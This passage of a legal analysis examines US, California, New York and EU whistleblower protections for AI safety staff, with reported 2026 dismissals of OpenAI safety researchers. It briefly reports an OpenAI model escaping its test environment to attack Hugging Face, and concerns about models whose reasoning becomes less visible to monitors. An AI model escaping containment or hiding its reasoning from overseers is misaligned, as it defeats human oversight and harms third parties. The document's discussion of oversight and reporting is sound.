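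The definition covers outsiders acquiring the company's technology, but not most harm that the technology does by itself. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An employee who had foreseen this would have had to report the containment failure as an AI violation, because it did not let an outsider acquire the model.

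The first part of the definition of "AI violation" covers any breach of federal law or regulation "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. This is broad enough to include deceptive claims to consumers, false statements to a federal agency and, read literally, unlawful pay practices on a team that trains models. However, federal law contains few rules written for AI, so this part alone would give little protection to an evaluator who reports that a model is dangerous.

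The second limb, the important one for safety staff, covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The standard for federal employees does not mention national security, so the bill adds that subject as well as covering a new group of workers. The bill sets no minimum number of victims and does not require the harm to come from a single incident or a listed kind of weapon. A model that helps a skilled hacker attack a hospital could qualify, although a human-directed attack probably would not under SB 53.

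Inside the company, an employee may report to a supervisor or to anyone she reasonably believes, even mistakenly, has authority to investigate or address the misconduct. Outside the company, she may report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, without telling her employer first. The list names Congress expressly, whereas SB 53's phrase "federal authority" leaves doubt about whether Congress is included. The list does not include journalists, the public or outside evaluation groups.

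### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers a report of danger, whereas the AI bill covers a report that someone has failed to deal with a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to pass the bill but delete the requirement of a failure to respond. They object that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and they find no comparable statute that requires both. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and federal whistleblower law gives the term no settled meaning, so they expect years of litigation over it. Meanwhile, an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had nothing to report.

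The first objection is partly overstated. The bill protects information about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so she does not have to prove that the company failed. She still has to show reasonable grounds for thinking it did, a second requirement that is often the harder one to meet. An evaluator knows her own results but may not know what her managers have done about them. They might respond to her memo by ordering a second test, tightening a filter and briefing a federal agency, all without telling her. Her belief that they did nothing might then be reasonable, but the company would say she should have asked.

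Timing seems to be a more serious problem. A failure to respond normally comes after an opportunity to respond. If an evaluator finds a danger on Monday, tells her manager that afternoon and loses her job on Tuesday morning, she has reported a danger but, read literally, not a failure to respond to it. An employee who waited a month and complained three times would have a stronger claim than one who reported the danger immediately, which is presumably the opposite of what the sponsors want.

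Her lawyer would have two answers. First, the bill protects information "regarding" an AI violation, and evidence of a danger is information regarding the failure to deal with it. Second, if the managers have already seen the results, continuing towards the release date may itself be the failure. A sympathetic judge could accept either answer, but a person deciding whether to write a memo has to predict whether a judge would, with no decided cases to consult.

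The third objection depends on what the company did. Lau and colleagues describe a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. An employee who gives such a warning and hears nothing can easily show that the company failed to respond. Her case is harder if the company holds a meeting, adds one safeguard and releases the model on the planned day. She and her managers would then disagree about whether the response was "appropriate", and a tribunal would have to decide at least whether her view was reasonable.

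There is still a respectable case for requiring a failure. Evaluators are paid to find dangers, so a statute that covered every report of danger would cover a large share of their ordinary work, including problems that the company fixed the same week. The requirement limits the law to complaints about the company's conduct. It also gives managers a reason to investigate warnings and record what they did.

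These benefits would probably be small, because the causation rules already address most of the problem. An evaluator who files routine reports all year gains nothing from the statute unless one of those reports contributed to her dismissal. Government engineers and inspectors also report dangers as part of their jobs, and the federal employees' standard has worked for them without the extra words. If Congress wants to keep the idea, it could protect reports of a danger or of a failure to respond to one, which would cover the evaluator dismissed on Tuesday morning.

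### Proposals to widen the bill

Gitau and colleagues would also extend the first limb to state laws on AI. As drafted, it covers only federal law, so an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 has not reported an AI violation. They note that California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have moved faster than Congress, and that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers a violation of "any law." They would also add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients, although the bill's phrase "regulatory or law enforcement agency" is not limited to federal agencies and arguably includes them already.

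The argument for leaving state law out is that the Department of Labor, which would hear complaints first, has no experience of state AI statutes, and that each state can protect people who report breaches of its own laws, as California does through section 1102.5. But state protections can miss some employees of companies that operate in several states. An evaluator in Austin who reports that her San Francisco employer is ignoring its safety framework may find that California's employment law does not cover her job, and Texas has no equivalent.

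Another proposal would protect people who test a developer's models while working for someone else. A researcher at an independent evaluation group may see that a developer has published only its favourable results, yet the developer does not employ or pay her. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access under a written agreement to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They compare this to existing protection for the staff of federal contractors.

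The gap is a little smaller than they suggest. The bill does not require the AI violation to be the employer's own, so if the evaluation group dismissed the researcher for reporting the developer to a federal agency, she could bring a claim against the group. She would have no claim against the developer if it ended her access or pressed her employer to remove her from the project. However, the proposed wording is very broad. It could cover a business customer that has early access to a model under a written agreement, and it is not obvious that an employment statute should govern a dispute over that customer's account. Limiting the extension to people engaged to test or audit a model would meet most of the need.

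Finally, the bill does not protect employees who refuse orders. Gitau and colleagues propose forbidding retaliation against employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe would require them to break federal law or a state law on AI, and against those who help a colleague make a disclosure. Their rule on refusals would be stronger than California's but weaker than New York's, because it would not cover employees who refuse to take part in something lawful but dangerous.

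### The evaluator under the bill

The evaluator's memo describes a danger that is clearly substantial, and specific because the memo identifies a capability, a measured result and a release date nine days away. Her managers had seen the results and kept to the date, so she could reasonably believe that they were failing to respond. Her manager is a listed recipient. The bill would therefore probably protect the memo, as sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 already do in California. It would also give her a federal claim, and she would not have to argue about computing thresholds or the number of likely victims.

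Her letter to the California Attorney General would probably qualify as a report to a law enforcement agency. Since Gitau and colleagues evidently doubt that the bill covers reports to state officials, she would be safer sending a copy to a federal agency or a member of Congress. Her refusal to sign the safety report and her disclosure to the outside group would gain no protection.

The bill would help the same evaluator far more if she worked in Austin or Seattle, where no general whistleblower statute covers private employees. It would directly protect her memo in every state.

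The bill would make the biggest difference in the variant about teenage users, because it would let her describe the harm as a danger to public health even though it builds up user by user. She would have to describe it carefully, because a court might regard "dependence" as a vague complaint about product design. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions chatbots that encourage users' delusions and can contribute to mental health crises. If her tests showed the model discouraging distressed teenagers from seeking help, she would have identified a likely injury, the people at risk and how it would happen.

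The words "failure to appropriately respond" would make her claim harder to establish here than in the main case. The company has probably taken some steps to protect young users, such as adding parental controls or break reminders, and would present them as an appropriate response. She would need to explain in her memo how her results showed that these measures did not work.

If she worked in New York, she would have some protection without a new federal law. Section 740 would protect her memo in the variant, however the company responded, if she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific. It would protect her refusal to sign on the same condition. She could also argue that the release might endanger the welfare of minors, which would let her write to a public body without first notifying her employer. New York law would not protect her disclosure to the outside group,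 because the group is neither a supervisor nor a public body.

### The bill in Congress

S. 1792 went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written to that committee's chairman in support of the bill. The sponsors have since looked for faster ways to pass it.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. (Sayidali and colleagues count protection for contractors as an improvement in the amendment, but S. 1792 has it too.) The defence bill then stalled. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, because Democrats objected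 to the President's military actions involving Iran and to the level of spending. The House passed its own version eight days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members of both parties were still seeking in November to add chip export controls to the year-end defence bill. The Grassley-Coons amendment would become part of the bill only if the Senate adopted it or negotiators for the two chambers included it in their final text.

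In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on November 5.

Meanwhile, two House members had released a rival draft on June 4, the 269-page Great American AI Act. They were Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year. It also contained whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues rate below Grassley's.

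The draft would have had to pass through as many as eight committees, so its authors divided it into separate bills. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven of these bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. It is unclear which bill, if any, now carries the whistleblower provisions.

The rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. The bill would require developers of frontier models to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by government-licensed independent organisations. The commerce secretary could restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bills could be recombined for a vote in December.

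The FRONTIER Act would help safety staff even without an employment clause, because it would create federal duties whose breach they could report. In California, section 1102.5 would protect those reports because it covers violations of federal law. Elsewhere, staff would still need a law like Grassley's bill to protect them.

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Any of these proposals that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must start over by reintroducing it. Grassley's bill has support in both parties, so the change of control won't necessarily hurt it, but Grassley will lose the chairmanship of the Judiciary Committee.

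### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law on subjects it regulates. S. 1792 has no clause on state law, and it would probably leave California's and New York's protections in place. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed a nuclear laboratory worker to bring a state claim over her employer's retaliation, even though a federal statute already protected nuclear whistleblowers.

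The wider AI bills pose a greater threat. The Great American AI Act draft would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, and Congress could have renewed the preemption. It would have left in place state rules on the use of AI and general state laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the preemption.

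Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). State rules that protect minors would survive. According to a summary that Trahan issued on November 19, more protective state laws would also stand. If the final text matched the summary, much of SB 53 would survive.

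Those three subjects match SB 53's duties in the Business and Professions Code almost exactly, but they do not cover section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which forbids retaliation. A covered employee who reported a catastrophic risk should keep her protection, because it does not depend on a breach of the duties that Congress would displace. The anonymous internal channel is more vulnerable to displacement. A developer could argue that monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors are risk-transparency obligations, though a court might well answer that they concern employees, not disclosure to the public.

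Employees who report a breach of SB 53 would be worse off because they would have to rely on whatever federal duty replaced the state one. They would lose protection if that duty were weaker, started later or gave the developer more discretion.

Neither proposal appears to preempt section 1102.5, since that section is not specific to AI. Section 1107.1 applies only to AI developers, so a broadly worded clause is more likely to preempt it. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence preserving state whistleblower laws, as Anthropic's draft federal bill would do. Without such a sentence, the first employee to rely on section 1107.1 after a preemption law passed would probably have to litigate whether the section still applied before a court considered why she lost her job.

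## Telling outside evaluators, the press or the public

A safety employee's legal protection can depend on whom she tells. The whistleblower statutes that might cover her protect only disclosures to managers, colleagues with the power to investigate, and public authorities. If her employer fires her for sending test results to a research group or a newspaper, she has no claim under those statutes, even if sending the same results to the Attorney General would have given her a strong one.

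In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not protect leaks to the press. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann were Boeing auditors who tested computer controls for compliance with the Act. After complaining inside the company, they spoke to a reporter for the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, and Boeing fired them for breaking its rules on contact with the media. They argued that a news story can prompt Congress to act. The court answered that Congress could have listed the media among the protected recipients if it had wanted to protect such leaks.

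Federal employees have more freedom to choose whom they tell. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" of a qualifying danger unless the material is classified or a law specifically forbids its release, which is why Teresa Chambers could rely on it after speaking to *The Washington Post*. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same standard of danger but restricts who can receive a protected disclosure.

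A Californian fired for talking to a journalist could try bringing a public policy claim, which does not require that the disclosure went to a listed recipient. She would still need a law that supports what she did, and a judge might treat the lists of recipients in sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 as the legislature's view of where such warnings should go.

### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, which Wang co-authored, on preserving people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, syndicated in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes what followed.

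In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason longer while writing less down. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed theirs with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

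On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked three of its safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. The company dismissed all three on October 1, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

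The parties agree that Korbak communicated with METR and Greenblatt and that OpenAI had assigned him to work with them. They dispute whether any of the three mishandled confidential information, and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, KJZZ reported. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the researchers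 mishandled.

The three give different accounts of what managers told them. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says managers told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the stated reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its complaint against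 Wang unclear. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had talked to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, and that news of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged the company to bring in outside auditors as promised, keep its models monitorable and preserve open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also wanted clear rules on outside contact, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are," in a passage that thezvi quotes. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

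Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on October 29. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and set a deadline of November 13. California's Attorney General sued the company three days after that deadline, but the suit concerns the Hugging Face attack and claims public nuisance and unfair competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Press reports through November mention no lawsuit by the researchers.

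OpenAI's vagueness does not show which side is right. An employer may have legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal from the public. But if the employees' account of the meetings is accurate, OpenAI also kept the details from them, which is harder to explain.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for "allegedly leaking information," according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Both worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

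In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he shared it with board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said the leak OpenAI cited was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. The company, he said, objected to a line about planning for highly capable AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

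Aschenbrenner says managers told him which document he was fired for sharing, so outsiders can at least judge whether sharing it was serious. They have no comparable document to examine in the 2026 case.

### The two disputes under the lists of recipients

If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, neither section 1102.5 nor section 1107.1 would protect him, because METR is not a government body, had no authority over him, and its staff were not his fellow employees. Section 1102.5 also protects disclosures made as part of the job, but only to the same recipients. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation of the same attack in September. An employee who gave those investigators the same logs, with reasonable cause to believe they revealed a violation, would have been protected.

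If the researchers are right that OpenAI dismissed them for internal warnings, the choice of recipient would not be a problem, because a manager qualifies under both sections and a board member or senior executive very probably does too. The content of the warnings would be the difficulty. A proposal to avoid a whole class of designs resembles a policy argument, and section 1107.1 would cover it only if it identified a foreseeable risk of catastrophe, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Wang's public petition for slower development is even more general. Opening an email by mistake is not a disclosure, although Wang's report of a danger at another time could still be protected.

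Aschenbrenner's memo also went to suitable recipients, but to be protected in 2024 he would have needed to point to a law that weak security violated. SB 53 now requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights, so an employee could use a similar memo to report a violation. The federal bill would cover such a memo more directly, as a warning of an AI security vulnerability. None of these laws would protect him for sending the other document to the three researchers.

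If an employee tells both an authority and an outsider, the first disclosure does not protect the second. Her employer may still dismiss her for telling the outsider, as long as that is its real reason.

### Joint letters and public criticism

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees, unionized or not, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection," and an employer may not punish them for it. Activity is concerted if employees act together, or if one of them speaks for others or tries to rally them. The Act has no list of permitted recipients, so employees acting in this way can address managers, customers, the press or the public.

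The National Labor Relations Act protects employees' concerted activity only if its purpose relates to their interests as employees, so it may not cover staff who act out of concern for the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that it did not protect two nurses' call to a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because the nurses were concerned about their patients and not about their own working conditions. A petition by a thousand AI employees for slower development is plainly concerted, but the Board could find that its purpose was public safety. A joint demand for clear rules on talking to outside evaluators, or for an end to pressure to sign misleading test reports, is much more likely to be protected.

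The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct others, or to effectively recommend such action. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy. An evaluator who only runs tests and reports results is probably covered, and the head of her team probably is not, but this depends on their duties rather than their job titles.

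Employees can also lose legal protection for what they say in public. In 1949, during a dispute over a new contract, technicians at Jefferson Standard Broadcasting's television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The leaflets did not mention the dispute, and the company fired the technicians. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), calling the leaflets disloyal. Under the rule that developed from this case, employees who appeal to the public should make clear that they are in a dispute over their work, and they lose protection if what they say is too disloyal, reckless or maliciously false.

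Employees who criticise their company in public may lose legal protection even if they mention a labour dispute. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minnesota campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick employees. The National Labor Relations Board protected them, but in *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017) a federal appeals court allowed the employer to fire the organisers because the posters attacked the product. Safety staff who warn the public about a model are nearly always attacking the product too. The National Labor Relations Act is therefore most likely to protect a letter that focuses on how the company treats its testers, stays accurate and reveals no trade secrets.

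California law may also protect employees who sign petitions. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. In 1979, the state's Supreme Court interpreted "political activity" broadly to include joining with others to advance a cause. Signing a petition that asks the federal government to slow AI development fits that description quite well, although these sections would not protect an employee who released confidential test results.

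### Public disclosure in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who go public after reporting to an authority, whether or not they first reported internally, if nobody takes appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. People may go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that the breach may present an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They may also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

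The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also shields them from liability if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. However, it covers only actual or very likely breaches of EU law, so it does not protect someone who discloses a danger that breaks no EU law.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to breaches of that Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Until August 2026, the directive protected people who used the channel only if their report concerned a law it already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee in Dublin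 who reports that her company skipped this work can cite a specific legal duty.

An employee in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report about the same model. But each member state puts the directive into its own law, and those laws do not ordinarily govern a job in California. If her employer dismissed her, she would have to rely on American law, which may not protect a report to a foreign regulator.

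### Embedded assessors

Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. The *Journal* reported that Anthropic told employees they should share information with METR, except for certain categories, such as model architectures.

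That instruction removes the usual ground for dismissing an employee who shows a METR assessor a test result outside the excluded categories, because she is doing what her employer asked. However, the employer can narrow or withdraw this permission, and it does not make METR a recipient under California law.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are more restrictive. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the four organisations the company chose have narrower assignments. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has six people working within OpenAI for four months. If approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).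 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

Apollo also cannot publish anything based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reproduces these terms and objects that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

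There is a reasonable case for checking what employees say, since a casual remark can be wrong and a published error would be unfair to the company. But an employee with a serious complaint would probably have to identify herself to OpenAI before she could explain it to Apollo. The anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires protects her identity better. If her complaint is that managers ignored the safety framework, it may also fall outside every assessor's assignment. Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on," according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

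An employee would have only a weak argument under section 1102.5 that an embedded assessor is a protected recipient. The section covers disclosures to another employee with authority to investigate, and an assessor with a company laptop and a desk somewhat resembles one, but METR and Apollo employ their own staff and advertise their independence. The federal bill is broader because it covers disclosures to an internal recipient whom the employee reasonably believes has authority to act, even if that belief is mistaken. Legislators could settle the question by naming assessors as recipients, and companies could provide much of the same protection by promising in writing not to punish employees for speaking to them. METR has proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff.

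### The public as a last resort

The best argument for protecting disclosure to the public is that the listed recipients may be unable to help. Managers may already have decided to release the model. The Attorney General may be unable to stop a lawful release and does not have to tell the public about a warning. OpenAI executives dismissed warnings about monitoring that came months before the Hugging Face attack, according to the House Democrats' letter. METR's public report on the attack had far more effect. It contributed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, after which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slower development.

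However, information can't be taken back once it is published. Test results may contain the steps that made a model dangerous, and a description of a model's design may help a rival or a hostile government. Anthropic cites both malicious use and commercial sensitivity as reasons for showing information to evaluators instead of publishing it. An employee who knows only part of the evidence may also cause a panic over a problem that colleagues have fixed. Companies that expect leaks may let fewer people see dangerous results, and safety staff would be among those who lose access.

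These objections apply most strongly to publishing technical detail. An evaluator can say that a model exceeded her company's limit on help with pathogens without explaining how to make a pathogen. It is harder to warn people about a model's design without revealing secrets about it. If a new architecture makes a model impossible to monitor, the public cannot understand the danger without learning something about the architecture, which is roughly the problem with the report on Astra.

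A rule like Article 15 would address much of the case against public disclosure, provided it protected the disclosure of only as much detail as the warning needed. It should also cover dangers that break no law, which the European rule does not. Article 15's ordinary waiting period is far too long for a model due out next week, so most urgent AI cases would depend on the exception for imminent danger. An employee who wrongly relied on that exception could lose her job, so she has good reason to report to an authority first when there is time.

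### The evaluator's disclosure to the outside group

The evaluator showed her results to an outside evaluation group, and no statute discussed so far protects that disclosure in California. Her position would be stronger if the company had invited the group in and told employees to share such results, because the company could then hardly call the disclosure a breach of confidentiality. She acted alone and out of concern for the public, so the National Labor Relations Act would probably not protect her either.

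In the variant about teenage users, that Act could be the only one of these laws that helps her in California. If she and two colleagues protested together that managers were pressing testers to sign reports the testers thought were misleading, they would be defending their own working conditions. So the Act would protect the protest, even though no law forbids the model's release.

Working in Dublin would improve her position in both cases, but not for the disclosure she actually made. The directive defines public disclosure as making information available in the public domain, and a private message to a research group does not clearly meet that definition. The group is not a competent authority either. She could therefore have more protection for a newspaper article about an imminent danger than for privately asking experts to check her results. In the variant, she could also cite the AI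 Act's ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. She would have to show reasonable grounds for believing that the model did so, and a finding that teenagers enjoy using it too much would not be enough.

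## Contracts that protect or silence staff

An employee's contract can restrict both what she tells outsiders and how her employer treats her. In California, employment is at will by default, but the two sides can agree otherwise, even without putting it in writing. A company may therefore have to keep a handbook promise to dismiss people only for good cause, or never to punish them for raising concerns.

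### Implied promises of job security

Daniel Foley lost his public policy claim in 1988 because his report served only his employer, but the court ruled for him on his contract claim. He alleged that the company had repeatedly assured him his job was secure. The court held that a jury could infer a contract from such assurances, even though he had worked there for less than seven years. The company's lawyer later acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times (1988) that dismissed employees could still recover their losses for breach of a written or implied contract.

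Under *Foley*, courts look at all the circumstances, including the employer's policies, the employee's length of service, any assurances of continued employment and the customs of the industry. In *Guz*, the California Supreme Court gave written policies special weight. When an employer issues formal policies to staff, a court may strongly infer that both sides treat them as terms of the job, partly because the employer also benefits from better morale and fewer lawsuits. The head of Guz's division testified that Bechtel dismissed people only for good reason or lack of work, but this did not help Guz because nothing showed that employees knew of such a practice.

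A contract can restrict dismissal in some situations but not others, and it can also restrict lesser penalties. The California Supreme Court held in *Scott v. Pacific Gas & Electric Co.* (1995) that courts can enforce an implied promise not to demote employees without good cause. This could help an evaluator whose managers move her to a junior job.

At-will clauses usually defeat these claims, though a clause in a handbook is not always enough. Bechtel's policy stated that employees had no agreements guaranteeing continuous service, but the company had also issued detailed rules on how it would dismiss people, and the court thought a jury could find those rules binding. A clause that the employee has signed is much harder to overcome. Brook Dore moved from Colorado to Los Angeles in 1999 to join an advertising agency that had told him it wanted "a long-term fix, not a Band-Aid." He then signed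 a letter stating that his employment was at will, and the agency dismissed him two years later. In *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that the letter ruled out any implied promise, made before or when he signed it, that he would be dismissed only for good cause. Offer letters in the technology industry routinely contain a similar sentence, so few safety staff could prove a general promise of job security.

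Even employees who could prove that their contract requires good cause for dismissal might gain little. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that jurors in a good-cause case decide whether the employer had a fair and honest reason, held in good faith, not whether the employee actually did what the employer believed. An employee who wins recovers only contract damages, not the punitive damages that a tort claim can bring.

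### Published policies on raising concerns

Some developers now publicly promise not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns, which is a narrower promise than agreeing to dismiss staff only for good cause. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* OpenAI issued a longer version in January 2026, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

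OpenAI's (2026) policy covers contractors as well as employees. They may raise any good-faith concern, meaning a reasonable belief, that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The harm need not reach a minimum size or involve a breach of law. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against people who refuse to take part in misconduct, which it defines to include breaches of its own policies. Employees and contractors may report to Congress, a regulator or the California Attorney General's hotline without telling the company first. As written, the policy protects more people and more kinds of warning than California's statutes do.

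However, the same policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. OpenAI made similar accusations against the three safety researchers it dismissed nine months later. The policy also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, so a manager who lowers an evaluator's rating after a critical memo can argue that the policy allows it.

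OpenAI's compliance staff work with subject-matter experts to review safety concerns that employees escalate. They check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. The company says this review is not a formal investigation. An evaluator could therefore follow the process correctly and learn only that her managers had already considered her results.

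Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to a separate assessment by AIWI, it covers suspected failures to follow the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not yet made public. Before the published policy was released, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reported that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy but had given the institute details of its protections in a survey.

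No American court appears to have decided whether an AI developer's promise not to retaliate is a binding contract. *Guz* supports the argument that it is. OpenAI issued a formal, detailed policy to its whole workforce, worded its ban on retaliation as a strict rule, and stood to benefit if employees relied on the policy, because the company wants to hear about problems early. The main text of the policy does not disclaim an intention to create a contract, though a handbook or an offer letter might.

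The company would cite the employee's signed at-will letter and *Dore*. She could reply that *Dore* was about a promise to dismiss only for good cause, whereas a promise not to retaliate still lets the company dismiss her for any other reason. If she joined before 2026, she could add that the policy came after the letter. The company might answer that the letter, like many others, allows changes to her at-will status only in a document signed by a senior executive. Her argument is reasonable, but she would be unwise to risk her job on it. A company that wanted staff to rely on its policy could add one sentence making the promise a term of their employment.

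### OpenAI's exit agreements

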